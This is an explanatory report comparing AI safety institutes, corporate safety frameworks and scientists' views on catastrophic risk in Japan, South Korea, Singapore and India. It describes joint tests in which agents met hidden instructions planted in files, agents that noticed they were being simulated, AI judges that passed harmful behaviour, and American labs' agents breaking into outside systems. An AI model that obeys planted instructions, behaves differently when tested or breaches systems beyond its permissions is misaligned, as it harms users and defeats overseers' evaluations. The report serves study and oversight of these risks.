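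The fear of a frozen gap applies to a permanent cap, which would hurt India. If only the leading developers slowed down, Indian developers would have more time to catch up, and a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would not affect them for now. Kumari writes that a pause aimed at American frontier models gives India no clear reason to stop building. If India can keep building during such a pause, its need to build is not a clear reason to oppose one.

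The demand for Indian evidence can become an argument against attending to catastrophic risk at all. A database of past harms will show many deepfakes and no catastrophes, however likely a catastrophe is. The committee knew incident reports would not be enough, since it also recommended scenario planning and simulation exercises. But a government with few specialists has to choose what they work on, and it may assign almost nobody to a risk that always comes second. The Mission's 0.2% for safety suggests this had happened by 2024.

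An uncontrolled AI agent could also do more damage in India as the country's banks, hospitals and ministries come to depend on such agents, wherever the developer is based. Safety tests before launch would fall mostly on foreign companies, and India's huge market gives it more bargaining power than Singapore has. The tests would conflict with India's development goals if a developer responded by withholding its best model, because ministers would then have to choose between the tests and access to the model.

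## What are the four AI safety institutes asked to do?

Japan, Singapore, South Korea and India set up state-backed AI safety institutes between February 2024 and January 2025. Their governments asked them to study risks, develop tests and give advice, but gave none of them the power to stop a company from releasing a model. Most of their published work concerns ordinary products, especially whether AI behaves properly in languages other than English. The South Korean institute also works on chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. The institutes give the least attention to loss of control over AI. They can examine the newest American models only if the developers agree.

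### Hosts, budgets and powers

Japan's institute was the first of the four. The government opened it on 14 February 2024 within IPA, a public technology agency, to examine ways of testing AI, according to the economy ministry's announcement, *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (METI, 2024). The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) lists twelve ministries and agencies that take part, including the defence ministry and the National Police Agency. Its executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer of the insurer Sompo.

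Singapore made an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, its AI safety institute on 22 May 2024 (NTU, *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute*, 2024). According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*, the centre leads the technical work, while IMDA, the agency behind AI Verify, sets policy and deals with other governments.

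The South Korean institute opened on 27 November 2024 as part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state laboratory. It started with eight people on loan from ETRI and planned to grow to about 30, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. It is the only one of the four institutes named in a statute. In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English edition (2026), the AI Basic Act names the institute in the title of Article 12.

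Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, announced an institute on 30 January 2025 and promised a "techno-legal approach", according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). IndiaAI, the government unit that runs the IndiaAI Mission, acts as a hub and assigns research to "cells" at universities, companies and public bodies. The institute has no central laboratory. The call for partners closed in July 2025.

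| | Japan | South Korea | Singapore | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 14 February 2024 | 27 November 2024 | 22 May 2024 | Announced 30 January 2025 |
| Host | IPA | ETRI | Digital Trust Centre, with IMDA | IndiaAI Mission |
| Legal basis | Government decision, before the 2025 AI law | Article 12 of the AI Basic Act | Government designation | Part of a spending programme |
| Staff | No figure in its 2026 overview | About 30 researchers in January 2026 | No separate figure | No separate figure |
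| Budget | No figure in its 2026 overview | No separate figure | S$50 million grant to the whole centre from October 2022 | About 0.2 billion rupees over five years for the Mission's whole safety programme |
| Stated tasks | Evaluation methods and standards; a hub for Japanese work; international agreement | Risk classification, evaluation, research, national-security risks, help for Korean companies | Testing tools, tests of languages and agents, studies of social effects | Indian tools and benchmarks, guidelines, training, preparation for next-generation AI |
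| Power to block a release | None | None | None | None |
| Access to frontier models | By agreement | By agreement | On request | None in its mandate |
| Main work | Guides for companies | Evaluations of Korean AI, work on weapons risks, forecasts | Joint tests with other institutes | University research projects |

The budgets are hard to compare. Singapore's grant began before the centre became a safety institute and also pays for other research, such as ways to share data safely. India's figure covers the whole "safe and trusted" part of the Mission, so the institute's own share may be smaller.

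The Korean institute does not have much power either, even though it is written into the statute. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), the American think tank ITIF recommended amending Article 12 so that the institute could test models already in use, monitor failures and publish what it finds. In India, the cybersecurity agency CERT-In, not the safety institute, obtained access to Claude Mythos.

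### From company guides to weapons risks

The Japanese institute writes mainly for companies. Its guides explain how to appoint a chief AI officer, manage data quality, choose what to evaluate, carry out red-teaming, and respond to incidents. A working group with private firms has branches for health care, robotics, data quality and conformity assessment (checking a product against a standard). Most of this is ordinary responsible AI work. The red-teaming guide could serve both responsible AI and catastrophic risk work, since testers can use similar methods to check whether a model produces insults or helps with a weapon.

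Singapore's institute concentrates on languages and AI agents. It worked with Japan's institute to translate local safety benchmarks, with Canada's to study whether AI judges reach the same verdict in different languages, and with South Korea's to test whether agents leak data during routine tasks. It also studies people's emotional dependence on AI and their habit of relying on it instead of thinking for themselves.

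Testing models in several languages bears on catastrophic misuse as well as product quality. If a model refuses to help with a nerve agent in English but answers the same question in another language, the English safeguard offers little protection. A multilingual test can reveal this gap only if it includes such questions, and the Singaporean institute describes its multilingual work in terms of reliability, fairness and cultural sensitivity.

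Of the four institutes, South Korea's has gone furthest in studying severe misuse. In January 2026 it hosted a four-day exchange, organised by the US State Department, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. About 30 of the institute's researchers met 11 Americans, some from two national laboratories, according to Korea AI Safety Institute's *[워크숍 업데이트] 인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026). They discussed how advances in AI could help people make weapons of these kinds, particularly biological ones. The Korean researchers presented tests of AI agents in closed environments, software that automatically generates weapons-related questions, and work on detecting attempts to get round a model's safeguards. They also visited the Agency for Defense Development, which researches weapons for the Korean military.

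The same institute also does work that any responsible-AI body might do, such as detecting deepfakes and helping Korean companies compete abroad. In March 2026 it released a Korean edition of the International AI Safety Report, which covers loss of control among other risks (Korea AI Safety Institute's *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026)). Two months later, its fourth forecast report listed the long-term behaviour of autonomous agents as one of three subjects for future governance. The translation and the forecast show that its staff follow the subject, but they are weaker evidence than an experiment.

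Little of this has an Indian equivalent yet. When Vaishnaw announced the institute, the government listed eight research projects and described their purpose as protecting data privacy and auditing algorithms. One, at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, is on machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, reported in March that tools and frameworks were still under development. The institute's mandate includes preparing India for "next-generation AI systems", but IndiaAI does not define these systems or name any danger they might pose.

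### How the institutes tested AI agents together

Japan, South Korea and Singapore helped found the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, along with the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Australia, Kenya and the European Commission (the network's *Mission Statement*, 2024). India is not a member.

The network's third joint exercise tested AI agents, and Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report the results. Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers gave each agent a task and simulated tools, such as one for reading a file, and recorded every step it took. They used three kinds of task:

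- The user asks for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. The agent should refuse.
- The user asks for something harmless, but a file contains a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent should ignore the instruction and finish the job.
- The user asks for something harmless that could go wrong, such as posting messages from a file when one of them contains a password. The agent should ask first or leave the password out.

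The testers ran two models as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, French, Farsi, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. People then marked each attempt as a pass or a fail, and two other models judged the same attempts so that the testers could compare the verdicts.

The larger agent passed about 46% of its tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. The smaller one averaged 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. The best results in the network's previous exercise, which tested only conversation, were about 99%. The agents were slightly safer in English overall, but only because of the larger agent's results, and Seah and colleagues found no consistent ranking of languages across types of task.

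The pass rates make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to use its tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in a failure of execution, which makes an agent less reliable but doesn't leak information. Each agent also attempted each language's tasks only once, so a gap of two percentage points is about three tasks.

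The comparison of judges matters more for future testing. One AI judge disagreed with the human markers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. When either disagreed with the humans, it was usually too lenient. In one case, an agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the AI judges classified the request as harmless. Disagreements were most common in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Telugu and Hindi are Indian languages, so an Indian ministry that relied on automated judges would have particular reason to check them.

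A few agents recognised that they were in a simulation. One invented an identity for a social security application and added that people should use "such simulations responsibly". In the English tests, the testers counted at least two such cases for the larger model and five for the smaller. If agents behave differently because they recognise a simulation, the tests could overstate or understate how dangerous they are in real use.

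Britain led the other part of the exercise, on cyberattacks, which measured the models' ability rather than their obedience. Two models tried to break into practice systems and find a hidden piece of text, ten times per task. They failed almost every time on a set of 40 professional-level tasks but did better on a set of 79 easier ones. On the hard set, one model used up its allowance of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failures, but doubling the allowance barely helped. Its problem was poor strategy, so letting it run longer would not have revealed more dangerous ability. Both models were much weaker than Claude Mythos, so their failures are weak evidence of what such a model can do.

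The institutes from South Korea, Canada and Kenya helped to analyse the cyber results. Those of Japan and Singapore worked on the other part.

### A network without "safety" in its name

In July 2025, the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) still used the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes. By January 2026, Seah and colleagues called the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain and the United States had dropped "safety" from their own institutes' names earlier in 2025. Britain replaced it with "security", and the American body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

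The new name describes the members' shared work of measuring models and improving the measurements, which can address either kind of risk. The change of name is weak evidence about whether members now care less about catastrophe, because the fraud tests and the cyber tests both took place under the old name. Japan, South Korea and Singapore still call their own institutes AI safety institutes.

### What 2026 changed in Tokyo and Seoul

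The July revision of Japan's Basic Plan gave the institute a larger role in evaluating advanced models. The institute's overview, dated 1 July, two weeks before the cabinet acted, describes its work as studying evaluation methods, writing standards and bringing organisations together. The institute has evaluation and security teams that could take on the new work, and the National Cybersecurity Office sits on its council. However, examining a model like Mythos takes different skills from writing a guide to data quality.

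Kim Myung-joo, who has directed the Korean institute since it opened, reviewed its first two years in an interview with ZDNet Korea on 19 November 2026. He said its main achievement was the ability to look for risks before a service goes into use. It had evaluated the models in the government's sovereign AI programme and taken part in checks on AI for the internet company Kakao and for the National Assembly. Outsiders may find this work hard to assess, because Kim said in January 2025 that the institute would keep its evaluation results confidential, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Director*.

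Kim told ZDNet Korea that the dangers of AI were only beginning, and that agents could now hurt people who had never used them. Some of his examples were everyday, such as candidates using AI glasses to cheat in the university entrance exam. He also said an agent could cause harm without a malicious user, if it has wider permissions than its owner realises and carries on without checking. He wanted a person to approve any action that is hard to undo, such as deleting important files or spending money, and a separate AI to monitor the agent. The joint exercise gives reason for caution about using an AI monitor, because its AI judges often passed behaviour that people would have failed.

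His largest unsolved problem was getting access to companies' models. Companies do not give the institute access just because it wants to evaluate their models, he said, so it must win access through diplomacy and rules while it improves its skills. He was clear that companies and the government decide whether a release goes ahead, and that the institute only supplies evidence.

Kim has also asked the government for a test facility that is cut off from outside networks and that Korean companies could share. If the American laboratories had enforced such isolation in July 2026, their agents could not have reached Hugging Face. The institute also plans to open a website in early 2027 where the public can report harm from AI, and 80 volunteers began looking for errors and dangers in November. Kim sees the facility and the website as parts of one job, so his institute is hard to assign to either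 camp.

### Are these responsible-AI bodies under a borrowed name?

A sceptic could say that the four governments copied the British institute's name for a different kind of work. The British institute was founded to examine the most advanced models for severe dangers, while much of the Asian institutes' output helps companies sell dependable products. The claim fits India best, since IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) announced its institute as one "for Responsible AI Innovation".

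South Korea's institute does much of what the British one does. It generates questions about chemical and nuclear weapons to test models, and the Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization* page lists AI risks to national security among its tasks. The Japanese and Singaporean institutes' published work is mostly about ordinary use, but they also helped to build tests for agents that receive hidden instructions or do more than the user wanted.

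*Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report that covers South Korea and Singapore, defines AI safety broadly enough to include harm to global systems. Its common examples are bias, leaks of private data, deepfakes and unreliable decisions. Officials in Asia had used "safety" in this broad sense since the OECD principles of 2019, before any of these institutes existed, so the institutes did not necessarily borrow the name from people worried about catastrophe.

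The claim is strongest for loss of control. None of the four institutes lists testing whether a model copies itself or resists being switched off among its main work. Lack of access partly excuses this, because nobody in Tokyo or Seoul can run such a test on a model that an American company keeps private. But developers also release capable models that anyone can download, and the network used two of them for its cyber tests. The institutes could run loss-of-control tests on those models without permission.

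## What have Naver, Samsung and other Asian firms promised?

Two companies from the four countries, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, promised in May 2024 to publish limits on the severe risks of their most advanced AI. Naver, which runs the country's leading search engine, published a framework within a month that named loss of control and misuse as the dangers. In July 2026 it replaced that text with one that covers the safety of its services and leaves out loss of control. Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on consumer devices and sets no limits on severe risks. Other firms in the region have mostly made promises about responsible AI, such as identifying AI-generated content.

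### The commitments made in Seoul

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Zhipu, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the Seoul summit. Each company's main promise was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), AGORA's archive copy of the text. A few more companies joined later. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, listed 20 signatories in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* in 2025, none of them from Japan, Singapore or India.

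The frameworks had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it. Companies agreed to explain how they chose these thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations, and make it possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes two ways to draw such a line. A risk threshold limits the danger itself. For example, a company could decide that its model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. A capability threshold is a specific ability, such as breaking into a well-defended corporate network without human help. Risk thresholds are more principled, but nobody can yet estimate such probabilities reliably, so most developers use capability thresholds.

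A company that reaches a threshold may continue only if its safeguards keep the remaining risk below that threshold. If no safeguards can do that, it has promised not to develop or deploy the model. This is the strongest promise in the text, but it is voluntary, and the company itself judges whether its safeguards are enough.

At the same summit, fourteen companies signed a different document, the Seoul AI Business Pledge. The Korea Times (2024) lists six Korean signatories: Samsung, Naver, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, KT and Kakao. They promised to cooperate with AI safety institutes and help people identify AI-generated content, according to Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development*. The two documents' similar names later caused some confusion about what Samsung had promised.

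### Naver's framework of 2024

Naver published its framework on 17 June 2024, almost eight months before the deadline. Naver's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) defines loss of control as AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species", which the company said went far beyond the effects of today's automation. The framework's main example of misuse is developing biochemical weapons.

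To address loss of control, Naver said it would assess frontier systems every three months, and sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. It set no regular schedule for less advanced systems. It would decide how to assess future, more powerful systems once their capabilities became clearer.

Naver suggested training compute as a rough indicator of performance. On that measure, a developer whose current model took 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train would make an extra assessment at 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> and another at 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Both are below 10<sup>26</sup>, the threshold at which South Korea's legal duties on large models begin.

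For misuse, Naver asked what a system was for and how much it needed safeguards. The answers led to one of four outcomes:

| | Low need for safeguards | High need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Release it and monitor it | Hold it back until further measures are in place |
| Special purpose | Open it only to authorised users | Do not release it |

Naver specified what would follow from a bad result only in this table, which it applied only to misuse. For loss of control, it said when to assess a model, but not which tests to run or what result would be alarming. It said more generally that it should release systems only after safeguards had proved effective. The Seoul commitments had also asked for a promise to stop training a dangerous model, but Naver did not make one.

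Two months later, Naver (2024) described its main model, HyperCLOVA X, as a "frontier AI model". The three-month cycle should therefore have applied to it, and Naver would have completed about eight assessments by July 2026. Neither edition of the framework gives the results of any assessment. Naver says it reports its safety activities in other publications, including an AI Safety Progress Report.

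### What Naver changed in July 2026

Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), dated 7 July, shifts attention from models to the services Naver builds with them. The company said it made the change because its services now combine several models, some from other developers, and because the same model can pose different risks in different services. Song Dae-seop, who leads Naver's AI safety policy, said that making a single model safe was no longer enough when tens of millions of people used services built from many models, according to *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026).

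Under the new framework, Naver staff first ask whether a service could harm users, other members of society, or the wider ecosystem around it. They then consider risks to life and physical safety, economic loss, and unjust discrimination. A service gets the strictest treatment if it could affect people strongly and belongs to a field that the AI Basic Act counts as high-impact. Naver assesses the impact of such a service before launch and keeps testing it afterwards. For a narrow service with little impact, Naver sets basic safeguards and makes improvements after launch.

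The new framework omits loss of control, the three-month cycle, the sixfold trigger and the explicit outcome "do not deploy", although Naver still decides after testing whether a service meets its standards. Naver says it based the new list of risks on the misuse risks in the 2024 version. The Seoul commitments allow companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why. Naver explained why it had turned to services, but gave no reason in the new framework for dropping loss of control. The American laboratories disclosed their break-ins later that month.

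In other ways the new framework is more concrete. Naver's AI Safety Center, founded by the company in March 2026, guides the teams that build services, and the board of directors makes the final decisions. Naver also promises to seek advice from independent experts on evaluations and important decisions. It has already used its new review procedure on AI Tab, a service it unveiled in June. Someone who lets Naver's shopping agent spend their money probably gains more from these rules than from the 2024 ones. But the new framework is a weaker answer to the Seoul commitments. Naver could still add loss of control back to the framework, since it notes that agents now act for users and promises to examine newly emerging risks.

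### Samsung's framework for consumer devices

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is five pages long and describes ordinary product safety. Staff check the quality of training data and keep records of it. They test models on public benchmarks for toxicity, bias and truthfulness, and a red team attacks them in an isolated environment. If the testers find a weakness, developers can retrain the model or choose a safer one, and the evaluators plan another test. Samsung names no severe risk, sets no threshold and does not say when it would stop developing or releasing a model.

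Samsung says on its *AI Ethics* page, last updated in June 2026, that it fulfilled the Business Pledge at the Paris summit, partly by announcing this framework. The page does not mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, although the British and South Korean governments named Samsung among the first signatories. METR lists Samsung separately from the companies that have published frontier policies and describes Samsung's document as an on-device framework.

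Samsung therefore published a framework by the deadline, but it covered a different subject from the one the company had agreed to address. By June 2026, Samsung's tests also covered "dangerous information" and misuse of what its models generate, which might include help with a weapon. Neither the framework nor the ethics page reports test results, and the framework has no revision date.

### Promises in New Delhi and reports from Japan

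Indian developers made their promises at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The Asia Group's *India's AI trajectory* lists Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket among the participants in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Cohere. The word "frontier" is misleading because neither of the two commitments is about severe risk.

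Under the first commitment, companies agreed to share anonymised, aggregated data on how people use AI, to inform government policy (IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*). The second is about evaluating models in more languages. Both fit India's emphasis on access to AI. The American firms on the list had already agreed in Seoul to publish risk thresholds, but the four Indian organisations had made no earlier promise about catastrophic risk.

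No Japanese company signed either Seoul document. Some, including NTT and SoftBank, have instead filed voluntary reports with the OECD on how they apply the Hiroshima process's code. They answer a questionnaire about how they identify and manage risks. Customers can learn from these reports what a company does now, but the reports do not commit the company to stop at a particular level of danger.

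### Naver and OpenAI compared

Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve AI safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). Naver's 2024 framework received 10%, the second-lowest score. The median was 18%, while Anthropic's framework received 34% and OpenAI's 2025 framework received 33%.

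| | Naver, 2024 | Naver, 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named dangers | Loss of control; misuse, such as biochemical weapons | Harm to life, economic harm, discrimination | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself; also forms of autonomy, such as self-replication |
| Measurable thresholds | Sixfold rise in performance triggers a new assessment; no level counts as intolerable | None | "High" and "Critical" levels, defined by what a model can do |
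| Commitment to stop | Withhold some systems because of misuse risks; nothing on training | No explicit condition | Safeguards required before release at High, and also during development at Critical |
| Outside checks | Work with universities; a public red-teaming event | Advice from independent experts | Outside tests when OpenAI thinks a release warrants them |

The largest difference is in the thresholds. Naver's sixfold rule set when its staff should look for danger, while OpenAI's levels also describe the dangers to look for. An outsider could dispute whether an OpenAI model had reached the Critical level, but could hardly do the same for a Naver model, because Naver never described a level that would be too dangerous.

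OpenAI's promises also have gaps. The company reserves the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions like pausing development. Companies typically addressed loss of control by describing research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they had ready.

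Like Naver, Elon Musk's company xAI weakened the text of its framework. It removed specific capability thresholds from the final version in August 2025, even though its Grok 4 model had already exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. Six other signatories of the Seoul commitments, including Zhipu and France's Mistral AI, had published no framework when SaferAI made its assessment.

The scores measure what companies put in writing. A company that promises an audit can score well even if it then hires a poor auditor, and a company that works carefully can score badly if it does not publish that work. SaferAI's researchers also disclose that the organisation helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Most importantly, agents from the two highest-scoring companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, broke into outside systems in 2026. Naver's low score is good evidence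 that its promises were vague, but weak evidence about how dangerous its models are.

### Does a company behind the frontier need thresholds?

The signatories defined frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Naver's models do not meet that definition. In December 2025 its new reasoning model scored 44 on an index where the leading Google and OpenAI models scored 73, according to Finejin's *Naver's new AI model ranks second among Korean models in global benchmark*. A month later the South Korean government dropped Naver Cloud, the company's AI and cloud subsidiary, from its sovereign model programme. Naver could reasonably argue that the commitments no longer cover what it builds.

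Naver could also argue that its safety staff are more useful elsewhere. If dangerous abilities appear first in American models, the company will learn about them before its own models have them, but a faulty shopping or health service could hurt its users today.

This argument wrongly equates danger with being at the frontier, which only describes how a model compares with others. Thresholds concern what a model can do, and one that can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous even if ten others are better at it. It may even attract misuse, because a criminal who is refused help by the leading models will look for one that is good enough and whose safeguards are easier to bypass. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot take it back.

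A trailing company does have more time to prepare, and it can learn from the leaders. It doesn't need to run every expensive test each quarter, but it could promise to run them all once its model reaches the general capability level at which leading developers first found a dangerous ability. It could also say in advance which results would stop a release. Naver's sixfold trigger was a simple version of this idea, and Naver could have kept it alongside the new rules for services with little extra effort.

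A service can create a risk of losing control even when the company did not train the model behind it. If Naver gives an agent access to payments and customer records, the risk depends as much on those permissions as on who trained the agent. Naver's new focus on services is well suited to this problem, but the company would have to name agents that evade supervision as one of the risks its staff look for.

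The more serious gap is among the companies that stayed in the state's programme. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced to the second round. LG AI Research and SK Telecom signed the Business Pledge but not the frontier commitments, and Upstage signed neither. The first Korean developer to approach the frontier may therefore be one that did not agree in Seoul to set thresholds, and the AI Basic Act would not require it to say in advance what would make it stop.

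## Do scientists in the four countries share the extinction concern?

Some scientists in the four countries share the concern. Eight people at Japanese institutions signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, as did six in South Korea, three in India and one in Singapore. The four experts whom the governments nominated to advise on the International AI Safety Report did not sign. Nor did most of the thousands of other AI researchers in these countries, but not signing is weak evidence of what someone thinks. Surveys include researchers who don't sign statements, but the published results describe Asia as a whole better than any of the four countries.

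### Counting the names

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* listed about 690 signatories in October 2024. The counts below group them by the country of their listed institution, regardless of nationality, and leave out unclear cases. For example, a researcher who grew up in Seoul and works for Google in California is counted under the United States.

A second text, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, appeared in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI systems and their users must never cross. The table applies the same rule to the names in the call's *Individual Signatories* list as of May 2026.

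| | Japan | South Korea | India | Singapore | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 extinction statement | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 18 |
| Of these, listed as AI scientists | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| 2025 red lines, initial signatories | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 2025 red lines, all signatories | 3 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 20 |

The four countries accounted for 2.6% of the names on the extinction statement and 2.2% of the roughly 227 initial names on the red lines call. Their order changed more than their combined share. Japan ranked first among the four on the extinction statement but last on the red lines call, while India moved from third to first. The numbers are so small that a few friends signing together can change the order.

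The extinction statement also addresses a single danger, while the red lines call covers several and does not use the word "extinction". The call warns that people will find it increasingly hard to exert "meaningful human control", but it also lists disinformation, mass unemployment and human-rights violations, so someone could sign it mainly because of deepfakes. Many of its signatories are not scientists. Two of Japan's three are business executives, and India's seven include students and the president of a peace walk.

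### Who signed, and who objected

Three scientists from the four countries signed both texts: Jinwoo Shin, a machine-learning professor at KAIST; Namkug Kim, who works on medical AI at Asan Medical Center in Seoul; and Satoshi Kurihara of Keio University, who became president of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence in 2024.

The other Korean signatories of the extinction statement include Alice Oh of KAIST, the 2023 general chair of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. In Japan, Hiroshi Yamakawa, who chairs a group that promotes AI modelled on the brain, signed the statement, as did the roboticists Yoshihiko Nakamura and Takafumi Matsumaru. Two of the three Indian signatories were AI scientists: Hema Murthy, a retired professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and Shrisha Rao of IIIT-Bangalore. The third, Alakh Pandey, founded the online education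 company Physics Wallah. Harold Soh of the National University of Singapore was the only signatory from Singapore.

Some people whose work is closer to responsible AI also signed the red lines call. Joon Ho Kwak leads a team at the Center for Trustworthy AI, part of a South Korean standards association. Urvashi Aneja founded Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group that also signed as an organisation. Their signatures show that people who work on trustworthy products can also want international limits on the most dangerous uses of AI, but do not prove that they fear extinction.

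The best-known scientist who did not sign the 2023 statement was Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported. He argued at the time that superhuman AI was not near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist yet. In the four countries, the nearest equivalent is Lee Kwang-hyung, the former KAIST president, who suspects that calls for a slowdown partly serve the leading companies. But Lee was commenting on the 2026 debate, and someone who objects to a slowdown could still sign the 2023 statement, which does not ask for one.

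### Is 2.6% a low share?

The four countries almost certainly supply more than 2.6% of authors at major machine-learning conferences, so by that measure they are under-represented on the extinction statement. KAIST alone usually ranks among the 20 or so institutions with the most papers at these conferences, and Singapore's two largest universities also publish heavily there. An exact ratio of the two shares would be misleading, because the signatories also include philosophers, physicians and the musician Grimes.

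Signatures on the extinction statement don't closely follow research output. Chinese institutions supply more papers to these conferences than those of any country except the United States, and several times as many as Japan's, yet mainland China has about eight signatories, the same as Japan. The University of Toronto, where Geoffrey Hinton is an emeritus professor, has 15, nearly as many as Japan, South Korea, India and Singapore combined. Toronto's AI researchers may well be more worried than those in Tokyo, but a difference this large probably also reflects who knew the organisers and early signatories.

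### The call to prohibit superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* goes much further than the other two texts. It calls for a ban on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build such systems safely and controllably, and strong public support for building them.

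More than 800 people had signed the petition by its launch on 22 October 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. By July 2026 the total had reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Future of Life Institute does not break this total down by country. Even a national figure would be weak evidence of scientists' views, since most people who sign such a petition are members of the public.

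The launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), names about 25 signatories whom the organisers considered persuasive, among them Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. None is from the four countries. The red lines campaign features 65 signatories on its main page, four of them from mainland China and none from the four countries. Organisers who want to influence the countries that build the strongest models have good reason to look for American and Chinese names first.

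Signatures on a later declaration would be even harder to interpret because it covers so many subjects. On 27 March 2026, a group of AI experts, Nobel laureates and former heads of government called on states to govern AI with urgency. The Elders, an organisation of former leaders, published the declaration in several editions, including a Chinese one. It covers military AI, weapons of mass destruction, surveillance, discrimination, and data centres' use of electricity and water, and it argues that AI safety should include effects on society, politics and the economy. A count of signatures would not distinguish people who feared a catastrophe from people who signed because of water shortages.

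### Experts in the room

Scientists can also work on catastrophic risk by helping to write a joint text. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together mainly Chinese and Western scientists since 2023, at meetings in Oxford, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. In Venice in 2024, participants warned that loss of human control or malicious use of AI could lead to catastrophe for all of humanity. Kwok-Yan Lam, who heads Singapore's AI safety institute, is on the Dialogues' roster. Lam is on neither of the lists in the table, so counting signatures would leave out one of the Singaporean scientists most involved in the subject.

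The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, gives governments a formal role. Each participating country nominated a member of its expert advisory panel. For the first full edition, in January 2025, the four countries chose:

- Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, for Japan
- Kyoung Mu Lee, a computer-vision professor at Seoul National University, for South Korea
- Denise Wong of IMDA, the agency behind AI Verify, for Singapore
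- Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, for India.

None of them appears on the extinction statement or the red lines list. They commented on a report that examines loss of control, but Bengio and the writers had the final say over its contents. Serving on the panel therefore suggests that they know the arguments but doesn't show that they think extinction is likely.

Ravindran's case is the most informative because he also chaired the committee that wrote India's AI governance guidelines, which put loss of control fifth among six risks. He had heard the case for taking loss of control seriously, so unfamiliarity on his part cannot explain its low position. The committee had to weigh it against problems that Indian officials already faced.

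### What researchers say in surveys

AI Impacts, an American research project, has surveyed machine-learning researchers several times. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues published the results of its 2016 survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). They wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading conferences in 2015, and 352 answered. The main question was when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

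Respondents either estimated the probability at particular dates or gave the dates when it would reach particular levels. The researchers turned each person's answers into a curve of probability over time and averaged the curves. The overall average reached 50% after 45 years, in 2061. The average for respondents from Asia reached 50% after 30 years, and the average for those from North America after 74.

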